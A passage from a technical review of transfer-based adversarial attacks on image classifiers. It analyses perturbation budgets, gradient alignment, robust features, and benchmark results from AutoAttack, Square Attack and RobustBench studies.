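They therefore recommend untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the main test, on images that all the models classify correctly. As a second test they use targeted attacks at 16/255, because general damage rarely makes a model predict one chosen class out of 999. The choice of test greatly changes the success rate. Between undefended models, OPS averages 71.9% for untargeted attacks at 16/255, 14.3% for untargeted attacks at 4/255, and 11.7% for targeted attacks at 16/255.

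The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% does not prove that image damage caused the difference, because a weakness the models share may also take more than four steps to exploit. Random noise with the same budget would be a more direct control, since it damages the image without using the surrogate's gradients. The objection about image damage also matters less for measuring vulnerability than for measuring transfer, since any successful perturbation within the budget counts, whatever its mechanism.

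### Why targeted success at 4/255 is near zero

Wang and colleagues combined two strict choices, a targeted goal and a budget of 4/255, and almost nothing transferred even between undefended models. Six of their seven attacks averaged 0.0% success, and the seventh, OPS, averaged 0.3%. PGD still produced the target class on its own surrogate for 99.4% of images.

For small perturbations, the change in a model's scores is roughly proportional to the budget, so 4/255 has about a quarter of the effect of 16/255. The smaller budget is still enough to reach the target class on the surrogate, because the attacker chooses the direction of every pixel change to suit that model. On another model, many of those changes do nothing or cancel out, and the remaining effect is seldom enough to reach the target class. An untargeted attack only has to reach the closest wrong class.

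A targeted success rate near zero at 4/255 provides almost no evidence about a defence, because undefended models have the same rate. Wang and colleagues call this test overly strict and do not recommend it as a main protocol. One of their attacks, AWT, which adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack, scored 0.0% even on the surrogate, so its failure on other models was not a failure of transfer.

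Rounding also matters more when the budget is small. Image files store pixel values in whole steps of 1/255, so saving an adversarial example can move each value by up to half a step. That is an eighth of a 4/255 budget but only a thirty-second of a 16/255 budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* recommends saving examples as image files before testing them, but some studies don't.

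### Converting between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets

If an image has d values and none changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is at most

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the largest norm is about 24.3 at 16/255 and 6.1 at 4/255.

The same formula shows how much of an ℓ∞ attack an ℓ2 training budget covers. The middle column gives the largest change an attacker could make to every value at once without exceeding the training budget.

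| ℓ2 training budget | Largest change to every value, in steps of 255 | Largest ℓ2 norm at 16/255, relative to the training budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 243 times |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49 times |
| 1 | 0.66 | 24 times |
| 3 | 1.97 | 8 times |

PGD's random start alone far exceeds these training budgets. If each value moves by a random amount between −16 and +16 steps, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is about 14. Random noise is much less harmful than an optimised perturbation of the same length, so the ratios in the table don't measure how easily an attack will succeed.

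The ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 rules out some changes that the ℓ2 budgets allow. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 25.5/255.

Developers have practical reasons for choosing small training budgets. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues note in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that ImageNet models are harder to defend against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones, so researchers typically use smaller budgets. A larger training budget can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. When Wong and colleagues doubled the budget from 2/255 to 4/255, this accuracy fell by 5.45 percentage points. Such a drop would raise the minimum attack success rate in any benchmark that counts all wrong labels as successes.

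### Sampling error and the choice of target classes

A success rate of 1.2% on 1,000 images means 12 successes. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.012 \times 0.988}{1000}} \approx 0.0034,$$

or 0.34 percentage points, and an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. With 500 images, the number that Wang and colleagues use, the same rate would rest on six successes and the interval would run from about 0.4% to 2.6%. If an attack never succeeds in 1,000 attempts, the long-run rate could still be as high as 0.4%.

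Small differences between such rates are therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another. If one attack succeeds on 12 images and another on 6 different ones, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four even if the attacks were equally good. The benchmark's targeted success rates of 0.0% to 0.3% on the adversarially trained model correspond to between zero and three successes, too few to rank the attacks.

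Testing more images does not remove the uncertainty that comes from using few target classes. TTP's ensemble had a 1.24% success rate against the most robust model, measured over nearly 500,000 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error would be only 0.016 percentage points, but they share just ten target classes. If one class had a success rate of 10% and the other nine had 0.27% each, the average would also be 1.24%. As an estimate for target classes in general, that average would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, nearly as large as the rate itself. The 1.24% is precise for the ten classes that Naseer and colleagues chose, but the average for all 1,000 classes could be quite different.

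## Gradient size and gradient alignment as the two causes of failed transfer

For a small perturbation, the effect of a transfer attack is roughly the target model's sensitivity to changes in the image multiplied by the fraction of that sensitivity the attacker's perturbation exploits. An attack can therefore fail because the model has low sensitivity, which makes it robust, or because the perturbation exploits little of that sensitivity, which means the attack transferred poorly.

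### The first-order account

Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image, and g_t the gradient of the target model's loss on the same image. (The subscript t stands for the target model here, not for the target class.) In the simplest untargeted attack, the attacker takes one step of full size on the surrogate, δ = ε·sign(g_s). The target model's loss then rises by about

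$$g_t\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\, g_t\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_1\,A, \qquad A=\frac{g_t\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)}{\|g_t\|_1}.$$

The norm ‖g_t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g_t, and A lies between −1 and 1. An attacker who knows the target model uses g_t in place of g_s. Every entry then contributes its full absolute value, so A is 1 and the gain is ε‖g_t‖₁. This is the largest first-order gain possible within the ℓ∞ budget, because no pixel value can move by more than ε. A is therefore the fraction of this maximum that the transferred perturbation achieves.

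A also measures how often the two gradients agree in sign, with each pixel value weighted by its importance to the target model. If they agree on a share p of the total weight, A equals 2p − 1, so an A of 0.2 means agreement on 60% of the weight and an A of 0.02 means 51%. For an image with 150,528 values of about equal weight, random signs would typically give an A within 0.003 of zero, so even 0.02 is well above chance.

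For a targeted attack, the target class's logit minus the true class's logit replaces the loss. Logits are the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. This gap starts out negative, and the attack has to raise it above zero. Even then, the attack can fail because a third class may have the highest logit. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, with g_s and g_t now the gradients of the gap in each model.

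Gradient size matters only relative to the gain the attack needs. If a developer multiplied all of a model's logits by ten, the gradient and the required gain would both grow tenfold, so the model would be just as easy to fool.

Adversarial training directly penalises large gradients, because it minimises the worst loss within the training budget, which to first order is the ordinary loss plus ε‖g‖₁. The training objective includes no other model, so any effect on gradient alignment A is a side effect.

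### Two models with the same transfer gain

In a hypothetical example, a targeted attack has a budget of 16/255 (about 0.063) and needs to raise the logit gap by 2 on each of two models.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm ‖g_t‖₁ | 20 | 200 |
| Alignment A with the surrogate | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Gain from the transferred perturbation | about 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Gain from a white-box step | about 1.25 | about 12.5 |
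| Budget a white-box step would need | 25.5/255 | 2.6/255 |

The transferred example fails on both models by the same margin, so even an attacker who could read the logits would see no difference. On model C, a white-box step also fails, and no surrogate can help because A cannot exceed 1. Model D is vulnerable at less than a fifth of the budget. The transfer attack on D failed only because of the surrogate, and a surrogate with an A of 0.16 or more would have succeeded.

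The threshold also explains why success rates can change abruptly. Raising A from just 0.15 to 0.17 on model D turns a failure into a success. If many images lie just short of their thresholds, a modest improvement in the attack can greatly raise the success rate. The normalised transfer rate compares numbers of images past the threshold rather than gains, so it does not estimate A.

### Where the linear approximation breaks down

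The account treats the target model's gradient, g_t, as constant between the original image x and the altered image x + δ. An exact version replaces g_t with the average gradient along the straight line between the two images. The accuracy of the approximation therefore depends on how close the gradient at x is to that average.

For ordinary networks, the gradient at x can be a poor guide. In *The Scissors Effect*, a study of how a surrogate's training affects transfer, Jiang and Chen (2026) added random noise of at most 1/255 to each pixel value and measured the average cosine of the angle between the gradients before and after. The cosine is 1 if the direction stays the same. It averaged 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees, and 0.36 for Swin-B, an ordinary transformer. Three adversarially trained models scored between 0.98 and 1.00. At 16/255,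 a white-box gain of 12.5 calculated from the gradient at x is therefore at best a rough guide for a model like D. The estimate is probably better for a robust model, although Jiang and Chen's noise was much smaller than that attack budget and was in random directions.

PGD recomputes the gradient at every step to account for changes in its direction. In a transfer attack, however, the attacker computes the gradient on the surrogate, so the attack can follow changes in direction that don't occur in the target model's gradient.

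A small ‖g_t‖₁ at the original image x is consistent with robustness but doesn't establish it. When a classifier gives the true class a probability close to 1, the gradient of its usual training loss is close to zero, even if the logits change steeply. Under gradient masking, the gradient may be tiny at x and large a few steps away.

### Evidence from small classifiers

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this account for general norms and tested it. Under an ℓ2 budget, the gain is ε‖g_t‖₂ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the cosine replaces A.

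They add a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is the variance of the loss at a given point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot from one training set to another, the attack is likely to settle on a local maximum that other models lack. Variability depends only on the surrogate, and in the first-order account it would show up as poor alignment.

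Their main image experiment used handwritten eights and nines, with 5,900 images to train the target models, another 5,900 to train the surrogates and 1,000 for testing. They repeated it ten times. For each of several learning algorithms, including small neural networks, they trained a more complex version and a simpler one that was strongly regularised, meaning heavily penalised for fitting its training data too closely.

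The simpler versions had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. They were also better surrogates, even when the attacker trained them on a fifth of the data. Both differences were statistically significant for every algorithm tested. Across pairs of models, the cosine between their gradients correlated with the ratio of the error rate under transfer attack to the error rate under white-box attack. This ratio is close to the normalised transfer rate, so the correlation supports the idea that gradient alignment determines how much of a model's vulnerability a transfer attack can exploit. A second experiment, on detecting malicious Android apps, gave largely the same results.

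Gradient size was less useful for comparing different kinds of model. The more complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable, and Demontis and colleagues advise against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms. The difference in logit scale described above is one possible reason.

None of these target models was adversarially trained. Djilani and colleagues, who list the evidence for ten theories of transfer, note that the original tests of gradient similarity included no defended models. The experiments therefore support gradient size and alignment as factors in general, but do not show how much each contributes to the low attack success rates on robust ImageNet models.

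### Robust and non-robust features

The derivation doesn't say why robust training should turn a model's gradient away from an ordinary surrogate's. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry it looks, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

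$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse what it indicates with a small perturbation. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, but adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust ones because the attacks generated during training make them point away from the correct label.

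To show that non-robust features really help classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take an image of class y and pick a wrong class for it by a fixed rule.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigns it to that wrong class.
3. Store the altered image with the wrong class as its label.
4. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

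Every training label looks wrong to a person. The new classifier still labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, accuracy reached 63.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that real images of the wrong class share.

If such patterns are properties of the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and perturbations that exploit them will transfer. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on a mislabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this dataset.

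Robust and non-robust features are less cleanly divided than their definitions suggest. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random wrong classes. This objection applies less to the version with a fixed rule, because its robust features point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with larger, robust ones. If so, an attack on an ordinary model might disturb some of the features a robust model uses, and gradient alignment would be low but not zero.

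### How robust training turns the gradient

Ilyas and colleagues also solve a simple case mathematically. Each of two classes follows a Gaussian distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same variances. If the features are independent, an ordinary classifier gives each one the weight μ/σ², where μ is its mean and σ² its variance. Training against a small ℓ2 perturbation leaves the means as they are but replaces each variance with

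$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where λ falls as the training budget grows. The added amount matters most for features whose variance was small.

Suppose there are two features: a broad one with mean 1 and variance 1, and a faint one with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They separate the classes equally well, but a much smaller perturbation can reverse the faint one. Setting λ to 4 for illustration gives these weights, which are also the entries of each classifier's gradient:

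| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the broad feature | 1 | 0.69 |
| Weight on the faint feature | 10 | 0.33 |
| Length of the gradient (ℓ2) | 10.05 | 0.76 |
| Smallest perturbation that changes the answer for an average input | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Robust training has made the gradient smaller and changed its direction. The cosine between the two classifiers' gradients is only 0.52, because the ordinary classifier relies mainly on the faint feature and the robust one on the broad feature. An attacker who uses the ordinary classifier to choose the direction needs a perturbation of length about 1.82 to fool the robust one. Attacks shorter than 0.95 fail because the robust classifier withstands every perturbation of that size, while those between 0.95 and 1.82 fail because the attacker used the wrong surrogate.

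The example shows that robust training can cause both kinds of failure in the same model, and that the attack budget can determine which one occurs. Its numbers don't apply to image classifiers, which have far more features and whose gradients vary from image to image.

### Adversarial examples that carry no features

If every adversarial example exploited features of the data, a sufficiently similar surrogate should in principle be able to find them all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that many do not. He attacked one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, while requiring ten other ResNet-18 networks to keep giving the correct answer. Each step followed the direction

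$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f,x,t)+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_i\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\Big),$$

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten, t is the target class and y the true class. The first term pushes f towards the target class, and the second removes whatever would mislead the others.

At 8/255, Nakkiran's examples fooled the network under attack 98.6% of the time but a newly trained ResNet-18 only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the first network 99.6% of the time and the second 52.1%. When trained by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, a network using Nakkiran's examples labelled 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one using PGD examples. Nakkiran's perturbations therefore carried almost nothing useful about the target class.

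All these networks had the same architecture, and none was robustly trained. PGD fooled the new network on about half the images, so the network was vulnerable, yet an attack that worked almost perfectly on its surrogate nearly always failed to transfer. Nakkiran had designed that attack not to transfer, so his result is little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary attacks.

He also shows how such weaknesses can arise without any non-robust feature in the data. In his example, a network must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand perturbations of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on nearly every test image after a perturbation of 0.01.

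Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed features were the only cause of adversarial examples. They took the failed transfer as further support for their explanation of why other examples do transfer. The two positions are compatible, but together they make failed transfer weaker evidence of robustness. A robust model might have weaknesses that no surrogate shares, and only an attack on the model itself would find them. Adversarial training should remove many of these weaknesses within the perturbation budget used in training, since the training attack searches for any perturbation that raises the loss, whatever the cause.

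### Gradient similarity on ImageNet

Djilani and colleagues measured gradient alignment on models with modern defences. For each pair of surrogate and target models, they computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two models' losses on the true class, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Robust target models aligned better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the robust models differed greatly in architecture and size.

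This is what the feature account predicts, and it is direct evidence that ordinary surrogates are poorly suited to attacking robust models. The evidence is less direct for targeted attacks, which depend on the gradient of a logit gap rather than the gradient of the loss for the true class. The cosine also differs from A, the quantity that matters under an ℓ∞ budget, in that A can depend on which model is the surrogate and the cosine does not.

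Suppose an ordinary model's gradient is 3n + r and a robust model's is r, where n and r are unrelated patterns of +1 and −1. The cosine between the gradients is 0.32. When the ordinary model is the surrogate, taking the sign of its gradient leaves only n, because 3n is larger in magnitude than r at every pixel value. A is then zero on the robust model, even though the surrogate's gradient includes r. When the robust model is the surrogate, A on the ordinary model is one third. So an attack made on an ordinary model can transfer worse than the cosine suggests.

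Both causes probably contribute to the low untargeted success rates that Wang and colleagues found between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255. Transfer attacks succeeded on at most 2.2% of the images and a white-box attack on 32.2%, so weak transfer accounts for the failures on at least 30% of the images, even though the two models share an architecture. The white-box rate is still low for an attack that accepts any wrong class, which suggests that the robust model is also less sensitive.

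### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Defenders can also lower alignment on purpose. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a defence that passes images through filters before they reach the classifier. Its theory, which assumes that gradients are bounded and change smoothly, links transfer between two filters to the squared cosine similarity of their gradients, which it calls gradient consensus. Low consensus should make an example prepared for one filter less effective on another, but it doesn't make the gradients smaller, so each filter could remain vulnerable to a direct attack. Squaring the cosine also removes its sign. Cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same consensus, but a perturbation made for the first filter would raise the second's loss at 0.5 and lower it at −0.5.

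Jiang and Chen provide a cleaner test of alignment because they hold the target model fixed. They attacked an ordinary Swin-B at 16/255 with untargeted examples made on six versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training budget. The success rate was 41.2% with the ordinary version, 88.4% with a training budget of 0.5/255, and 44.4% with 8/255. Swin-B's sensitivity was the same throughout, so only the quality of the perturbations can explain the differences. The decline at larger training budgets fits a hypothesis in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) that strongly robust networks ignore many features that ordinary ones rely on.

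Another experiment by Jiang and Chen shows the limits of measuring alignment only at the original image. They used a common technique that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step of the attack. Averaged over four ordinary target models, the technique raised the success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary surrogate but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with a robust one. They then measured how it changed the sign agreement between surrogate and target gradients at the original image.

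For the ordinary surrogate, agreement rose by 0.0053, with a clear rise in all three model pairs tested. For robust surrogates, it fell by only 0.0004 on average, and the change was distinguishable from sampling noise in just two of nine pairs. Alignment at the starting point therefore barely reflects a loss of ten percentage points in attack success. The first-order account may still hold along the attack's path, where the gradients can differ from those at the start. But a similarity matrix computed on unaltered images, like that of Djilani and colleagues, can't be relied on to predict how often a many-step attack will succeed.

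## Attacks run directly on the target model

A direct attack runs on the target model itself, so its failures can't be due to a poorly matched surrogate, but they can still be due to a poor search. The direct success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the vulnerability rate, like the transfer success rate, but it is usually much higher.

### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack because badly tuned attacks had made many defences look more robust than they were. AutoAttack combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model tested. Three are white-box attacks that take 100 steps per run, and the fourth uses only queries to the model.

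Two of the white-box attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size so that large early steps explore the permitted region and smaller later ones refine the best image found. It starts with steps of twice the attack budget, or 8/255 for a budget of 4/255, and checks the loss at fixed points, the first three after 22, 41 and 57 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

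The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient vanishes when the model is very confident. Suppose a model's three highest logits for an image are 10, 6 and 2. If the developer multiplies every logit by 100, the model classifies exactly as before, but the probability of the top class now rounds to 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The other version therefore uses the difference of logits ratio,

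$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example the ratio is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the model is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.

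The third white-box attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. It also targets nine classes in turn. The query attack is Square Attack, described below.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein ran it at 4/255 on a ResNet-50 that researchers at MIT had adversarially trained, using 1,000 ImageNet images:

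| Attack | Accuracy left | Share of correctly classified images broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 31.0% | 51.1% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 27.7% | 56.3% |
| FAB, targeted | 28.4% | 55.2% |
| Square Attack | 46.8% | 26.2% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 27.6% | 56.5% |

The last column is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy without an attack. This is a direct success rate because it excludes images the model already got wrong.

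The MIT researchers reported a robust accuracy of 33.38% for this model, measured with ordinary PGD. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 non-random defences that Croce and Hein tested. They recommend it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack measures untargeted vulnerability because it counts any wrong answer as a success. Two of its components aim at particular classes, but they try only the nine most likely wrong ones. A high AutoAttack success rate therefore can't show that a low targeted transfer rate is due to weak transfer.

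### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that uses only the scores a model returns for each class. It tries random changes to the input and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by either +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. With the default settings and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are 50 pixels wide.
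3. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and set every value in the square to the original value shifted by that amount, cutting off anything outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Send the new image to the model and compute the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score.
5. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and discard it otherwise.
6. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model gives a wrong answer or the queries run out. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the last squares are 3 pixels wide.

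The squares suit convolutional networks, which process an image through small square filters. In a test on 1,000 images with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on every image the model had classified correctly, using 73 queries on average. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels over the image instead, the average rose to 339.

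The attack never computes or estimates a gradient, so misleading gradients can't stop it. On a digit classifier with such gradients, it reduced robust accuracy to 16.7%, compared with 59.8% for PGD with 100 restarts.

The lower bound from Square Attack depends on the number of queries. Useful changes are harder to find by chance on a robust model, so an attacker who stops after 1,000 queries will miss examples that more queries would have found. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries, but Square Attack alone still broke only about half as many images in the table above as each white-box attack did, even though it also ran directly on the target model.

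### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Each ranking uses the same attack and budget for every model. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so an ImageNet entry does not directly measure robustness at 16/255.

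*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard lists both a model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, the lowest that any attack has reached. The two can differ. MixedNUTS, a defence that combines two networks, keeps 70.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but its developers had already reduced this to 69.71% with a version of AutoAttack adapted to their method. The lower figure is the better estimate of the model's robustness, but it is still only an upper bound.

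An attack that uses AutoAttack can still be a transfer attack. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, ran AutoAttack on one RobustBench ImageNet model at 4/255 and then tried the resulting images on others. On average, 30.9% succeeded. They define success as fooling the model. If that includes images the model already misclassified, clean error could account for much of this figure, which looks high for transfer between defended models. The ResNet-50 in the table above misclassifies 36.6% of unaltered images.

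### RobustBlack's first experiment

Djilani and colleagues used RobustBench models to compare transfer, query and white-box attacks at the same perturbation budget. All their attacks are untargeted, and the main experiments use a budget of 4/255 and the same 5,000 ImageNet images as RobustBench. In the first experiment, they ran black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 models, one undefended and one adversarially trained.

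The transfer attacks use an undefended WideResNet-50-2, a wider network of the same family, as the surrogate. LGV, the strongest of these attacks on the undefended model, first trains the surrogate for five more rounds at a high learning rate and saves 40 versions along the way. The attacker then optimises the image against these versions, so that the result depends less on the details of any one.

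Two other attacks use both surrogates and queries. BASES attacks ten undefended surrogates at once and uses the target model's outputs to adjust each surrogate's weight. TREMBA trains a generator on four undefended surrogates, then uses queries to search among the perturbations the generator can produce. Square Attack had a budget of 1,000 queries and used no surrogate.

LGV succeeded on 90.11% of images on the undefended model and 2.92% on the adversarially trained model. The success rate fell from 89.56% to 3.56% for TREMBA and from 81.08% to 2.83% for BASES. Square Attack had the highest success rate on the adversarially trained model, at 16.05%.

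Djilani and colleagues define success over all images, but they appear to have counted only those the model had classified correctly. With 5,000 images, each success would add 0.02 percentage points, but several of their rates are not multiples of 0.02, such as 0.63%, which did not vary between runs.

LGV's success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 2.92% in the comparisons between defences but 1.33% in two other tables, apparently for the same test. Square Attack's 79% success rate is not reliable evidence about the robust model at 16/255. It appears in a sentence about attacks at 16/255 that doesn't name the model, but elsewhere Djilani and colleagues write that the rate drops from 79.04% to 16.06% when the model is adversarially trained. The 16.06% matches the robust model's result at 4/255, so the 79% probably belongs to the undefended model at 4/255. No table confirms this,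 and the bar chart of the experiment includes both budgets, with solid bars for 4/255 and dashed bars for 16/255.

### How far each reading holds at 4/255

AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The same study includes Swin-L, a large transformer that ranks among the most robust ImageNet models. Dividing each model's black-box rates by its AutoAttack rate gives the normalised rates:

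| | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | Swin-L, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| LGV transfer | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| Square Attack divided by AutoAttack | 36.6% | 33.3% |
| LGV divided by AutoAttack (normalised transfer rate) | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Images AutoAttack broke and LGV missed | at least 40.9% | at least 25.0% |
| Images AutoAttack did not break | 56.2% | 74.0% |

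On the ResNet-50, weak transfer explains at least 40.9 of the 97.1 percentage points by which LGV fell short of 100%. Most of the remainder is images on which AutoAttack also failed. The model may be robust on those, though a stronger attack could still break some of them. Weak transfer and robustness therefore each explain a substantial share of the failures on this model. On Swin-L, weak transfer explains at least 25.0 of the 99.0 points, so robustness could explain up to three quarters of the failures.

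Adversarial training made the model more robust, but it reduced the success of transfer from an undefended surrogate far more than the success of white-box attacks. At 4/255, white-box PGD succeeds on more than 99.9% of the images that an undefended ResNet-50 classifies correctly. On the robust model, white-box success falls by a little over half, to 43.84%. The success rate of LGV, the transfer attack, falls by 97%, from 90.11% to 2.92%. If the normalised transfer rate had stayed at about 90%, LGV would still have succeeded on nearly 40% of images.

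If LGV's true success rate on the ResNet-50 is 1.33%, its normalised transfer rate there is 3.0% instead of 6.7%, which strengthens the case for weak transfer. LGV's normalised rate would then be lower on the ResNet-50 than on Swin-L, but the other attacks show the opposite pattern. TREMBA's success rate is 8.1% of AutoAttack's on the ResNet-50 and 4.8% on Swin-L, and for BASES the figures are 6.5% and 4.8%. Swin-L's advantage against black-box attacks therefore seems to come partly from poorer transfer and only partly from greater robustness.

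Djilani and colleagues also checked whether the attacks had stopped too early. With four times the computation, TREMBA's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 rose only to 5.24%, and BASES did not improve. In a test at 16/255, running LGV for five times as many steps raised its success rate from 15.16% to 16.39%. More steps on the surrogate evidently do little to correct an attack direction that suits the surrogate rather than the target.

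### Rankings of defended models

The second experiment extends the comparison to nine defended models. Three are ResNets with standard adversarial training. Four are much larger networks, two transformers (Swin) and two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt), whose developers added extensive pretraining and data augmentation to adversarial training. The other two are a small transformer with convolutional first layers and an ensemble of a robust and an undefended network. For seven of the models, the study gives exact rates for Square Attack as well as AutoAttack and LGV:

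| Adversarially trained model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | LGV transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 2.58% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 0.92% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 0.91% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.03% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.07% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attacks can be a rough guide to robustness to black-box ones. This fits the difference between the ResNets and the larger networks, but not the order within each group. ResNet-18 is the most vulnerable of the seven to both direct attacks, yet LGV succeeds on it less often than on the other two ResNets. Those two are closer to the surrogate in size and design, which may help the perturbations transfer. Ranking the three by transfer alone would therefore make ResNet-18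 wrongly appear the most robust.

Square Attack, by contrast, ranks the seven models in the same order as AutoAttack. Its success rates are 32% to 41% of AutoAttack's, so it underestimates every model's vulnerability. The factor is similar across models because Square Attack searches on the model under test.

### A mixed ensemble

The ensemble is a clearer case of surrogate and target model sharing weaknesses. It is a MixedNUTS model that combines the outputs of a robust Swin-L and an undefended ConvNeXtV2-L, with the aim of keeping the robustness of the first and the accuracy of the second. It ranks second among the ImageNet models on RobustBench, with a robust accuracy of 58.50%, and AutoAttack breaks it less often than any other model in the study. Several transfer attacks nevertheless succeed on it more often than on any of the three plain ResNets:

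| Attack at 4/255 | Mixed ensemble | Three adversarially trained ResNets | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 25.48% | 42.87% to 50.53% | 25.98% |
| MI-FGSM | 2.03% | 1.28% to 1.68% | 0.56% |
| VNI-FGSM | 2.48% | 1.35% to 1.72% | 0.64% |
| BASES | 4.77% | 2.35% to 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TI-FGSM | 1.76% | 2.26% to 2.81% | 1.14% |
| TREMBA | 2.94% | 3.22% to 4.06% | 1.25% |

MI-FGSM, VNI-FGSM and TI-FGSM refine PGD by smoothing the surrogate's gradient in different ways. Of the 12 attacks that use a surrogate, seven succeed more often on the ensemble than on each of the three ResNets.

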